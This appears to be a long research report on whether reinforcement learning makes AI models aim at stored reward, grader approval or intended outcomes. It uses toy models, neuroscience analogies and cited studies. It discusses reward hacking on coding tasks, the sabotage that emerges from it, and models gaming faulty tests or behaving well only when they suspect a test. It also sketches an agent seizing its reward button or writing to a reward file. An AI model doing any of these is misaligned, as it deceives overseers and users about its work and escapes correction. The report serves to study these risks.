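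In a second maze, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They found that the preference arose because agents detected the target through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference.

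### Reliable features and easy ones

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or that the agent encounters more often. Research on image classifiers has tested the role of simplicity more systematically. Hermann, Mobahi, Fel and Mozer (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract and use it. They built artificial datasets with two features, one more predictive and the other more available, and measured how much each network relied on the more available feature at the expense of the more predictive one.

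Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias towards the available feature. In models used in practice, making the less predictive feature of a more natural dataset easier to extract also strengthened the bias.

A small calculation illustrates why ease matters. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs. One is +1 or −1 and always indicates the right label. The other is +2 or −2 and is right 97% of the time, roughly how often "the software works" matches reinforcement in the imaginary run. If both weights start at 0, the first update to each is proportional to the input's size and to how much more often the input is right than wrong. The classifier then multiplies the input by its new weight, so size counts twice. The perfect input therefore contributes 1² × 1.00, or 1, and the larger one contributes 2² × 0.94, or about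 3.8. The classifier initially relies nearly four times as much on the less accurate input.

With enough training, this linear classifier would rely almost entirely on the perfect input, since only that input predicts the exceptions correctly. The experiments suggest that nonlinear networks correct the early preference less reliably.

For a coding agent, the stored reward is the most predictive target, but it probably isn't the most available. It never appears in the agent's input during an episode, whereas the request, the code and the test results do. A bias towards available features would therefore favour working software or passing tests over the stored reward. Classifiers learn from labelled examples and don't choose actions, so the evidence from them is only suggestive here. A model that has read a lot about graders may also find the idea of a grader very easy to use.

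### The same behaviour under different instructions

Researchers can test this more precisely in language models, because they can keep the rewarded behaviour the same and change only the context in which the model learns it. In inoculation prompting, for example, they ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with training responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but answered in English once that instruction was removed. They suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

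The toy rule for special-casing illustrates the size of this effect. Ordinarily the agent special-cases with probability 0.2, and one reward of 1 raises the log-odds by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.4. If a prompt requesting special-casing has already raised the probability to 0.9, the same reward raises the log-odds by only 0.5 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.05. After the developers remove the prompt, the probability is about 0.21, compared with 0.27 if they had trained without it.

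*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested the method with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. A model that learned to hack these tasks also started to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Changing one line of the system prompt to present hacking as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases.

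The grader rewarded hacks in both versions of the training, so working software matched the stored reward no better with the new line than without it. The models still learned different things, which the number of mismatches can't explain. The new line can explain the difference because it changed what the hack meant, letting a model hack while following its instructions.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, where a model hacked more after training on only honest answers. They sampled the model's answers to coding problems under a system prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every answer that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. Hacking increased even on problems from the same distribution as the training problems. The remaining answers were honest, but the reasoning that led to them discussed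 hacking more than usual, and the model learned that reasoning along with the answers.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a model reasons about how to satisfy the tests in 5% of its ordinary attempts. Half of those attempts end in a hack, as do 2% of the others, for an overall rate of 4.4%. Under the encouraging prompt, the model reasons this way in 40% of attempts. After the researchers remove the hacks, about 25% of the remaining examples still contain such reasoning. If the model learns to reason this way equally often without the prompt, and half of those attempts still end in a hack, its overall hacking rate rises to 14%. The honest endings should also teach the model to hack less often after such reasoning, but hacking still increases overall unless that rate falls from 50% to below about 11%.

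This is a problem for the argument about stored reward. The model trained only on honest solutions, so no mismatches pushed it away from the intended outcome, but it moved away anyway. Grading the final answer perfectly doesn't determine which reasoning gets reinforced along the way.

### How a small lead grows

Geodesic's toy model shows that policy-gradient training can change the relative odds of two strategies even when they earn the same reward. This differs from Bayesian updating, which leaves the relative odds of two hypotheses unchanged when the evidence fits both equally well.

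The model chooses among a few actions, and a number θ for each action sets its probability π. On average, each update changes these numbers in proportion to:

π(action) × (reward of the action − average reward)

Two equally rewarded actions have the same second factor, but the more common one has a larger first factor, so that action grows faster. Geodesic proves that the ratio between the two best actions keeps increasing as long as some worse action remains.

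Suppose a coding agent starts by trying to do what the user wants on 12% of attempts and trying to satisfy the grader on 8%. Both approaches always succeed, and the other 80% of attempts fail. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the first approach accounts for about 89% of attempts and the second for about 10%. The first approach's lead has grown from three to two to more than eight to one, even though the two goals never led to different results. If the starting shares had been swapped, trying to satisfy the grader would have gained the same lead.

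Real training samples only some of the possible attempts, so chance also affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started from an exact tie ended very differently, depending on what the model happened to try early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the variation. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates.

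The toy model also covers motivations that produce the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. Geodesic gave the simulated agent an aligned pattern of thinking and a misaligned one, both equally good at the training task. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two looked the same throughout training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside training. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) that found similar dynamics in language models artificially built to contain a mixture of policies. Geodesic doesn't treat the simulations as proof that ordinary language models learn this way.

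A starting lead is less secure when the rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's cases, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and a hack always works. If the hack starts out rare enough, the agent first learns to be honest, because honest attempts are common and much better than failing. Once few failures remain, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest attempts have almost no advantage, while the hack has an advantage of about 0.2 and becomes more common from then on.

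How long that takes depends heavily on how rare the hack is initially. If 1% of attempts start as hacks and the rest are honest, it takes about 270 average updates with a step size of 1 for hacks to reach 50%. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 2,500. Enough training always favours the higher reward in this model, but developers might stop long before then.

### How many kinds of task it takes

Geodesic's model has only one task. *Physics of RL* asks what happens when reasoning about reward is useful on many tasks and can spread from one to another. Let p be the probability that an attempt involves such reasoning, S the expected reward when it does, and L the expected reward when it doesn't. The expected reward on a task is then:

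pS + (1 − p)L

L is the *local skill*, such as knowing how dates work in a particular library, and S − L is the *skill gap*. The toy model represents p, S and L as logistic functions of three adjustable numbers, z, x and y. Raising the expected reward by gradient ascent changes them at these rates:

- dz/dt = a × p(1 − p)(S − L)
- dx/dt = b × p × S(1 − S)
- dy/dt = c × (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

Under the first equation, the agent reasons about reward more often whenever doing so earns more than the alternative. Under the other two, the agent's skill at each approach improves in proportion to how often it tries that approach. The constants b and c are the *learnabilities* of the two skills, and a sets how quickly the frequency of reasoning about reward changes.

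On a single task, training can favour reasoning about reward over a local skill if the agent starts out much better at reasoning about reward or learns to do it faster. But if the agent rarely reasons about reward at first, it gets little practice at it, and the local skill has plenty of time to catch up.

Learning on one task can transfer to others. If N tasks are equally similar and a fraction k of each change carries over to every other task, the constant that governs learning speed is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)k. More tasks therefore speed up whatever transfers well. If the habit of thinking about the grader transfers and local skills don't, the habit will take over before the local skills catch up, given enough tasks. *Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of tasks for which this happens the *critical diversity*.

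A simplified case is easy to work out. Suppose S starts at 0.6 and L at 0.4, all three constants are 1, the habit of reasoning about reward transfers perfectly, and neither skill transfers at all. With one task, the local skill catches up before p has risen noticeably above its starting value of 1%. The number of tasks needed for the habit to win depends on where it starts:

| Initial share of attempts that reason about reward | Approximate critical number of tasks |
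|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

While p is small, it grows at a rate proportional to N × p², so a habit that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many tasks to become common in the same time. If the skill of earning reward by reasoning about it also transferred perfectly, the first figure would fall from about 300 to about 50.

The numbers depend on the assumptions, but simulations in *Physics of RL* found the same general pattern when tasks differed: fewer initial attempts at reasoning about reward meant that more tasks were needed. The simulations placed up to 10,000 tasks in an abstract space, where nearby tasks shared more learning than distant ones. Because the post scaled each simulation to keep the results within a practical range, only the slopes are informative, and the critical numbers of tasks mean little.

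The prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking also requires that reasoning about reward gives a skill advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills do. A commenter on the post argued that if such reasoning relies on local skills anyway, the agent may do better to improve those skills directly and avoid the extra reasoning. The post's model includes no penalty for that extra reasoning.

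The model also doesn't distinguish between the possible targets near the weight update. Its author explained in the comments that it doesn't specify whether an AI would think of reward as what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or a number in a particular place in memory. At most, the model predicts when a target of this kind will emerge.

A narrow strategy can fit the rewards and still not survive training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and derives a threshold that a strategy's advantage must exceed for training to strengthen it. A correct method that is difficult and specific to one field can fall below this threshold because other methods do better, so training weakens it and favours more widely usable methods.

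### Predictions and measurements

Much of this theory has not yet been tested on goals. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments on tasks where reasoning about reward helps a language model. Researchers would first train the model to reason this way often enough that reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit. They would then train it on single tasks and on groups of tasks, and measure whether reasoning about reward transfers better than local skills. They could also check whether training on more tasks lowers how often the model needs to reason this way at the start.

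Most arguments like these are still qualitative. Apollo Research presents the measurements from Trait Selection Decomposition, described earlier, as a shared way to test them.

Variety can also hold back narrow skills when the amount of training is fixed. If developers spread 100,000 episodes over 10 tasks, a skill that is useful on only one task gets 10,000 episodes of practice. If they spread them over 10,000 tasks, it gets 10. A strategy that works on every task can be practiced in all 100,000 episodes either way.

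### When both strategies are general

Strategies other than seeking reward also work across tasks. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too, and the post's author agreed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for are general without being hacks. Working out what the user wants and doing it is also useful on nearly every task, as is careful debugging. CoinRun is an encouraging example, since varying the coin's position made agents more likely to pursue the coin itself.

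The kind of variety therefore matters. Moving the coin separated the intended goal from its proxy. Adding thousands of new coding tasks with the same sort of faulty tests would separate reward-seeking from local tricks, but would do little to favor the intended goal over reward-seeking. If both strategies transfer equally well, variety helps the agent learn both faster, and which one training selects depends on which starts out more common, how quickly the agent improves at each and how much reward each earns.

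Mismatches matter here because they create differences in reward. In the imaginary run, an agent that wants working software misses 205 rewards in 10,000 episodes, so a reward-seeker has an advantage of about 0.02 per episode. Under Geodesic's update rule, if reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts and the rest aim at working software, reward-seeking would take about 2,600 average updates with a step size of 1 to reach 50%. If developers eliminated nine-tenths of the missed rewards by fixing the tests, it would take about 26,000. With the original tests, starting reward-seeking at 0.1% instead of 1% would slow it nearly as much.

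If the developers fixed every test that penalises honest work, reward-seeking would lose its advantage. Any remaining failures would then increase the lead of whichever strategy was more common at the start.

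## Humans and dopamine as a test of the argument

People are a useful test of the argument because they learn partly from a reward-like signal, can find out how it works, and can say what they want. The agents in CoinRun also learned from reward, but they had no concept of it.

Certain neurons in the midbrain release *dopamine*, a chemical that affects how the connections between other neurons change. If dopamine carries the brain's teaching signal, it is a better predictor than food, friendship or success of which actions a person will learn to repeat, because those things affect this kind of learning only through dopamine. The argument from fit then implies that people should come to aim at dopamine, or at something very near it. But most people aim at things like dinner, company and a better job, and they still want these after reading about dopamine.

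Most people don't pursue the dopamine signal itself. Turner, who doubts that reward will become a policy's main goal, counts this as evidence. How strong this evidence is depends on how closely the brain resembles a training system and on why most people don't pursue the signal.

### A light and a drop of juice

The modern idea of dopamine as a teaching signal comes largely from experiments on monkeys. A monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Before it learned the task, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due.

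Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained this pattern with an equation from computer science. They proposed that the firing tracks a *reward prediction error*:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the learner's prediction of the reward still to come, and γ discounts later rewards. The error is positive when events are better than predicted and negative when they are worse. The learner then changes its prediction by a fraction of the error. Jensen (2023) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* that the errors gradually move back from the reward to whatever comes before it.

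Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and each error changes the prediction by half the error. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it is always 0. On the first trial, the light means nothing to the monkey, so it produces no error. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0, or 1, so the prediction attached to the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0, or 0.5, because it is an unexpected sign of juice. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5, or 0.5, and the prediction rises to 0.75.

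| Trial | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Second | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| After many trials | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| After many trials, but with no juice | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows match what the neurons did in trained monkeys. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

Dopamine therefore corresponds more closely to the advantage than to the stored reward, because the advantage also subtracts an expectation. A reward that an animal fully expects produces no burst, so an animal that aimed at the bursts would look for surprises rather than a reliable supply of juice. The trained monkeys kept reaching for the lever even though the juice itself no longer produced a burst.

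### How much of the theory survives

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the resemblance between dopamine and prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also expect researchers to either substantially revise the theory or abandon it.

Some exceptions require only a small change to the theory. In one brain region, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The simplest version of the theory rules this out, but a version in which predicted value climbs more and more steeply near the goal allows it. Other findings are harder to reconcile with the theory. Dopamine neurons that connect to different regions behave differently, and some respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. Dopamine also helps animals learn associations that involve no reward.

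*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) poses a further challenge to the standard theory. Burke and colleagues trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The mice took 94 trials on average to learn when trials were a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. The total time was about the same, so leaving out nine trials in ten did not slow learning. The standard theory gives no reason to expect this, because it treats the amount learned per trial as an adjustable setting. Burke and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each reward triggers learning about which cues came before it.

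Dopamine still drives learning in most of the rival accounts, and the comparison with AI depends on that. But if dopamine carries several kinds of error, some unrelated to value, then no single number in the brain corresponds to the stored reward. "Aim at dopamine" would then be a vaguer goal than "get a 1 stored in memory", and people's failure to adopt it would be less surprising.

### From a meal to a synapse

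For learning from reward, the brain's version of the chain is roughly:

outcome → sensory evidence of it → innate reward circuitry → dopamine release → synaptic change

The outcome might be a nourishing meal, and the evidence for it is the taste, the smell and the feeling of a full stomach. Innate circuits respond to this evidence, much as a grader scores a piece of work, and influence how much dopamine the midbrain releases. The dopamine affects how *synapses* change. Synapses are the connections between neurons, and they are the brain's counterpart to a network's weights.

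As in the imaginary coding run, each link can fail. A diet drink tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effect on other neurons, so a dose can bypass the circuits that respond to food or company. If we could record every stage of the chain, we would find the fewest mismatches with reinforcement at the dopamine stage.

### What animals do with a direct route

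In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds put an electrode in a rat's brain and pressed a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the enclosure where it had last received a shock, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) started a long line of research in which animals stimulate their own brains.

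In one of Olds's later experiments, a rat could turn on the current by stepping on a pedal. With no current, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, they stepped on it at least 200 times in the first hour. According to Macmillan's textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some rats kept going for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour. Schultz and colleagues add that rats often choose this stimulation over food and sex.

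These rats behaved much as the argument predicts. Once they could act almost directly on the signal, they neglected the things that normally cause it. Yet Olds's first rat returned to the place where it had been standing when it received the current, not to the electrode, which was in its head wherever it went. The current had strengthened its tendency to go to that place.

Electric current affects many kinds of neuron at once, but *optogenetics* lets researchers stimulate dopamine neurons alone by making them sensitive to light. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice readily learned to press a lever for this stimulation without any natural reward. The mice adjusted their rate of pressing when the number of presses required changed. Their pressing for stimulation did not fall off the way pressing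 for food does as an animal becomes full.

*Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015) showed that stimulating dopamine neurons is also enough to produce compulsive behaviour, which in this research means carrying on despite punishment. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into a hole for three seconds of stimulation, then added a half-second foot shock with every third stimulation. In three groups of mice, 6 of 20, 6 of 20 and 12 of 24 carried on, or 38% overall.

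*Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* reports a similar experiment in which about half the mice carried on. Most of the mice that preferred a natural reward, or only slightly preferred the stimulation, gave up. The figures for cocaine are lower. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, 8 of 35 mice (23%) resisted punishment, as did about 20% of rats in an experiment described in the review *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*.

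The animals that carried on didn't clearly want the stimulation more. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, persistent mice worked about as hard as the others for one more dose and reacted about as fast to a hot surface. Other parts of the brain made the difference. When the researchers suppressed a region that helps animals respond to threats, the number of mice that carried on rose from 6 to 16 in one group of 20. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) found that strengthening one pathway between brain regions made mice that had quit start pressing compulsively, and that weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

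The teaching signal was much the same in all these mice, so it doesn't by itself determine how much an animal will sacrifice for it. It's unclear whether the persistent animals have a goal or a habit. Yang and colleagues suggest that their persistent mice may have been pressing out of habit, which would fit the definition of compulsion but not this report's definition of a goal.

### Drug users and the experience machine

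People who take addictive drugs also divide into a minority who become dependent and a majority who don't. Anthony, Warner and Kessler analysed a large American survey from the early 1990s and found that about 32% of people who had ever smoked tobacco had been dependent on it at some point. The figures were 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 9% for cannabis. Many people never try heroin, often because they know what it might do to them. Those who do try it therefore aren't a random sample, and we can't tell from these percentages what would happen if everyone tried it.

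In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, while their bodies floated in a tank. He expected people to refuse because they want to do things, not only experience doing them. When Dan Weijers put the scenario to respondents in a 2014 study, 84% refused.

Some of that reluctance may have come from not wanting to leave a familiar life. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave it. 46% chose to stay when they were told nothing about their real life, 87% when they were told they were really in prison, and 50% when they were told they were really a rich artist in Monaco. If people strongly wanted contact with reality, many more of them should have chosen to leave.

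But the machine offers pleasure, which isn't the same as dopamine. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. He and his colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain still made the facial movements that go with pleasure when they tasted sugar. *Crosstalk Between Kappa Opioid and Dopamine Systems in Compulsive Behaviors* explains Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of addiction, in which wanting grows without a matching growth in liking. Someone at an advanced stage of addiction may want a drug intensely but get little pleasure from it.

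Refusing the machine is therefore evidence against the idea that people aim only at pleasure. It's weaker evidence about dopamine, which nobody offered them.

### Where the credit goes

People acquire most of their goals before they have heard of dopamine. *Blocking* suggests why learning about dopamine later might change those goals so little. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and experimenters then play a sound along with the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the whole reward, so the prediction error (the reward received minus the reward predicted) is 1 − 1 = 0, and the rat has nothing to learn from.

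By analogy, a child who enjoys a parent's praise has already learned that praise predicts something good. When the child learns about dopamine years later, the idea adds nothing to that prediction. It could gain credit only by predicting rewards that familiar things don't, such as the reward from a dose of cocaine.

Such a dose can have an outsized effect because expecting a drug doesn't cancel its action on dopamine. Suppose each dose adds an error of 1 that no prediction can remove. At the same learning rate as before, the drug's predicted value rises by 0.5 with every dose and reaches 5 after ten, while the value of the juice never exceeds 1. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a similar theory of addiction, which researchers still dispute.

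Steinberg and colleagues reversed blocking in rats by stimulating their dopamine neurons, which was enough to make the rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. This is direct evidence that dopamine drives learning. But the rats learned to value the cue, not the dopamine, so the signal can determine how much an animal learns without being what the animal learns about.

One reason may be that animals don't normally perceive dopamine release, whereas they can see a light and taste juice. In *Optoception*, mice did learn to use artificial stimulation of their own brains as a cue, even when the stimulation wasn't rewarding, but a light is much easier to notice than an ordinary change in brain chemistry. A coding agent likewise can't see the stored reward during an episode.

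Byrnes uses the same facts to explain credit assignment, the process that determines which things gain value when a reward arrives. On this account, an agent that learns the way a brain does will come to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward, and mostly won't come to want the reward signal itself. Byrnes's example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a big red button on a wall. The agent will probably want the button pressed, and may seize control of it. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it understands buttons well enough to use them in its own projects.

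If the agent shorted the wire, it would get a reward and want to do it again. Until then, it judges the plan by the values it already has, and the plan would destroy the button it cares about. Byrnes argues that, in the same way, understanding exactly how cocaine works doesn't get anyone addicted to it.

A commenter thought this was too delicate to rely on. A very simple agent might be satisfied with videos of the button, a cleverer one would care about the button itself, and a slightly cleverer one might notice the wire. Byrnes replied that watching a video brings no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would lose interest, much as a person with depression may turn off music that has stopped being enjoyable. This reply works for anything further from the reward than the button, but not for the wire. Shorting the wire does produce reward, so Byrnes's agent is safe from it only as long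 as it never tries it.

Something that has gained value can keep it after the original reason has gone. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. Researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by giving it to the rats with a chemical that made them ill. The rats still pressed a lever to get the cue, which suggests that they valued it for its own sake. The maze agents that collected useless keys had similarly turned a means into an end. People also acquire new ends by copying them from other people.

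### Reward as evidence about value

There may also be a deeper reason why a learner wouldn't pursue its own reward signal. In standard reinforcement learning, the same quantity updates the learner and is what the learner should maximise. De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes in *Evidentialism about Reward* that these are different quantities in natural minds. On this view, the mind tries to achieve *basic value*, which it can't observe directly, and reward signals are evidence about how much basic value something has.

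The proposal compares reward with sight. Light on the retina helps a person judge how far away an object is, but the judgment is about the object, not the retina. Likewise, a reward signal from eating can change how much a person values a food without becoming the thing they value.

Suppose someone thinks a new food is equally likely to have high or low basic value. Their innate circuits respond to 80% of high-value foods and 20% of low-value ones. If the circuits respond to this food, the probability that its value is high rises from 50% to 80% by Bayes' rule. But if the person first takes a pill that always makes the circuits respond, the probability should stay at 50%, because the response would occur whatever the food was like.

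A person who knows about the pill can disregard the response, just as they can disregard an optical illusion once they know how it works. An agent that reasoned this way would have no motive to stimulate its own reward circuits, because that would only give it misleading evidence. It could also revise its values without any new signal. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

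The learning works only if the signals are right on average. If basic value is healthy eating but the circuits respond to sugar, the learner won't arrive at the right values. It would need other evidence to discover the problem, as Everitt and colleagues' house robot would.

Cohen's idealised agent also treats rewards as evidence, but it can never rule out that the signal itself is what matters. De Font-Reaulx's proposed learner avoids this result because the proposal defines basic value as something other than the signal. The proposal therefore shows that an agent could coherently learn from reward without wanting it, but not that training would produce such an agent.

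Policy-gradient training gives full weight to a reward even when it came from a fault in the grader. People also give some weight to artificial rewards, since someone can know exactly why they crave a drug and still crave it.

### Wanting things close to the signal

Many people pursue pleasure, comfort and status for their own sake, and these are close to what innate circuits respond to. The assumption behind the comparison so far, that people aim at things far from the signal, is therefore only partly true.

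Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that natural selection is too slow to set people's goals directly, so their goals must grow out of patterns of reward. These goals can depart far from what evolution selected for. Birth control, for example, can improve people's lives while reducing the number of their offspring. On this view, addictions depend on the same processes as ordinary goals and differ only in their time course, since the preference for a drug comes and goes while a goal survives such temporary preferences.

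If descendants are the outcome at the far end of the chain, people's goals have moved a long way towards dopamine at the near end, without reaching it. But a coding agent that stopped at the corresponding point would aim at the grader's verdict and still game faulty tests. The human case is therefore much stronger evidence against the stored reward as a goal than it is for the intended outcome.

Byrnes gives an example of how people might distinguish between things that all lie near the signal. A mathematician longs to prove a famous theorem, and Byrnes guesses that the desire comes from two innate drives, curiosity and a wish to be liked or admired. The mathematician then gets several offers:

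| Offer | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| A pill that leads to real insight and real admiration, but not for this theorem | The mathematician accepts |
| Someone else's proof, in secret, with all the public credit | At least some people accept |
| A pill that gives a false memory of having proved the theorem | The mathematician refuses |
| A pill that gives the same motivating feeling without insight or admiration, much like cocaine | The mathematician refuses |

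These are guesses, not experimental results. If they are right, people pursue the things that set off their innate circuits but don't want to trigger those circuits' output directly. Byrnes thinks human social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, so admiration may not feel rewarding to someone who knows it is undeserved. A grader that examines only finished code gives the agent no such reason to avoid undeserved passes.

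Language models, unlike children, already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so blocking may not protect their first goals. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of how animals learn from cues, illustrates the difference. If two equally noticeable cues appear together from the start, each ends up with half the credit. If one is three times as noticeable, it gets three-quarters.

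Suppose that during its first successful episodes, a coding agent represents both "this fixes the user's problem" and "the grader will accept this". The second idea could then get some of the credit from the beginning, rather than being learned after all the credit had gone to the first. Networks don't necessarily divide credit this way, but the order in which a person learns about food and dopamine is a poor guide to how credit is divided in a model that knows about both tasks and graders in advance.

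The direct route may also be easier for a model to take. A person needs a drug or surgery to act on dopamine directly, whereas a coding agent might need only write access to the right file.

### How much one species can show

Evolution may have protected people against short-circuits of this kind, because an animal that stimulated its own brain until it starved would leave few descendants. The skull already keeps the signal out of reach. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that evolution had also made the brain's structure and learning rules more complicated to prevent the most harmful cases. Byrnes knew of no examples, and thought evolution could have solved the problem by changing what the innate circuits reward.

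Such safeguards would make people a poor guide to networks that lack them. Christiano raised this objection to Turner's use of the human evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely people would be to care about the outside world even if systems that learn from reward usually came to care about reward. Christiano thought it would still be fairly likely, because evolution could choose among many kinds of learning and add other mechanisms. If the probability is 80%, people's concern for the world can favour Turner's view by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise a probability of 50% to at most about 56%.

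Turner put the probability at about 20%, which would multiply the odds by up to 5 and raise a 50% probability to as much as 83%. He reasoned that evolution might have had little to select against, because an ancestor who cared only about the pleasant feelings of eating, sex and watching children grow up would still have had to eat, have sex and look after the children. When somebody asked whether such a parent would die to save a child, Turner accepted that this counted somewhat against his estimate, though he could imagine a parent learning to do it for status.

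How much the human case should change our view is therefore uncertain, but it does show that the best predictor of reinforcement need not become the learner's goal, even when the learner knows about it. This refutes any version of the argument in which a perfect fit is enough to prove that the predictor becomes the goal. It doesn't show that a trained model won't adopt the best predictor as its goal, because some people and many laboratory animals do come to pursue the signal, or something very near it, after they have experienced a direct route to it. A model could have the same experience in training if it finds a way to raise its reward directly and the algorithm reinforces what it did.

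## Testing which target a trained model follows

Electrode experiments on rats were informative because the rats had to choose between the current and food. A coding agent that repairs functions and passes reliable tests never faces such a choice, so we can't tell from its ordinary successes which target it follows.

Researchers can test which target a model follows by setting tasks on which the targets favour different actions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzle worlds in which the score leaves out something the designers care about. Even before training on the puzzles, language models earned high scores while doing badly on the hidden objective. Reinforcement learning on the score widened this gap. But behaviour that looked safe could also come from misunderstanding the puzzle.

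A task of this kind shows what a model does but not why. An agent that complies with the faulty calendar test may be aiming to pass, but it may also believe that its users want the test satisfied, or be acting out of habit. If it is aiming to pass, its answer should change when its belief about the grader changes.

A better test therefore picks two targets, makes the model believe that they conflict, and then reverses the belief while leaving everything else alone.

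### Putting a belief into a model

The simplest way to give a model a belief is to write it in the prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) started with this method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, and a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

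In other transcripts, the method fails. One model decided to follow the users because it expected graders to reward that. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. A reward-seeking model that suspects a test will behave the same way as a model that aims to help, so good behaviour in such a test is only weak evidence that a model aims to help.

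Højmark and colleagues used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a false claim as fact. This gives the model the belief without showing it in the task. They used about 4,600 documents for each side of a conflict. In one, a transcript of a company meeting, a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling double quotation marks a commitment. The documents describe what people and graders prefer, but they never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could then simply imitate that behavior.

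The researchers chose three matters of coding style that have no single correct answer. One was whether to build a Python list in one compact line, called a *comprehension*, or in a loop of several lines. The other two were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or let the program fail.

The early experiments described only one party's preference at a time, and this didn't work. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European law that required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that its grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

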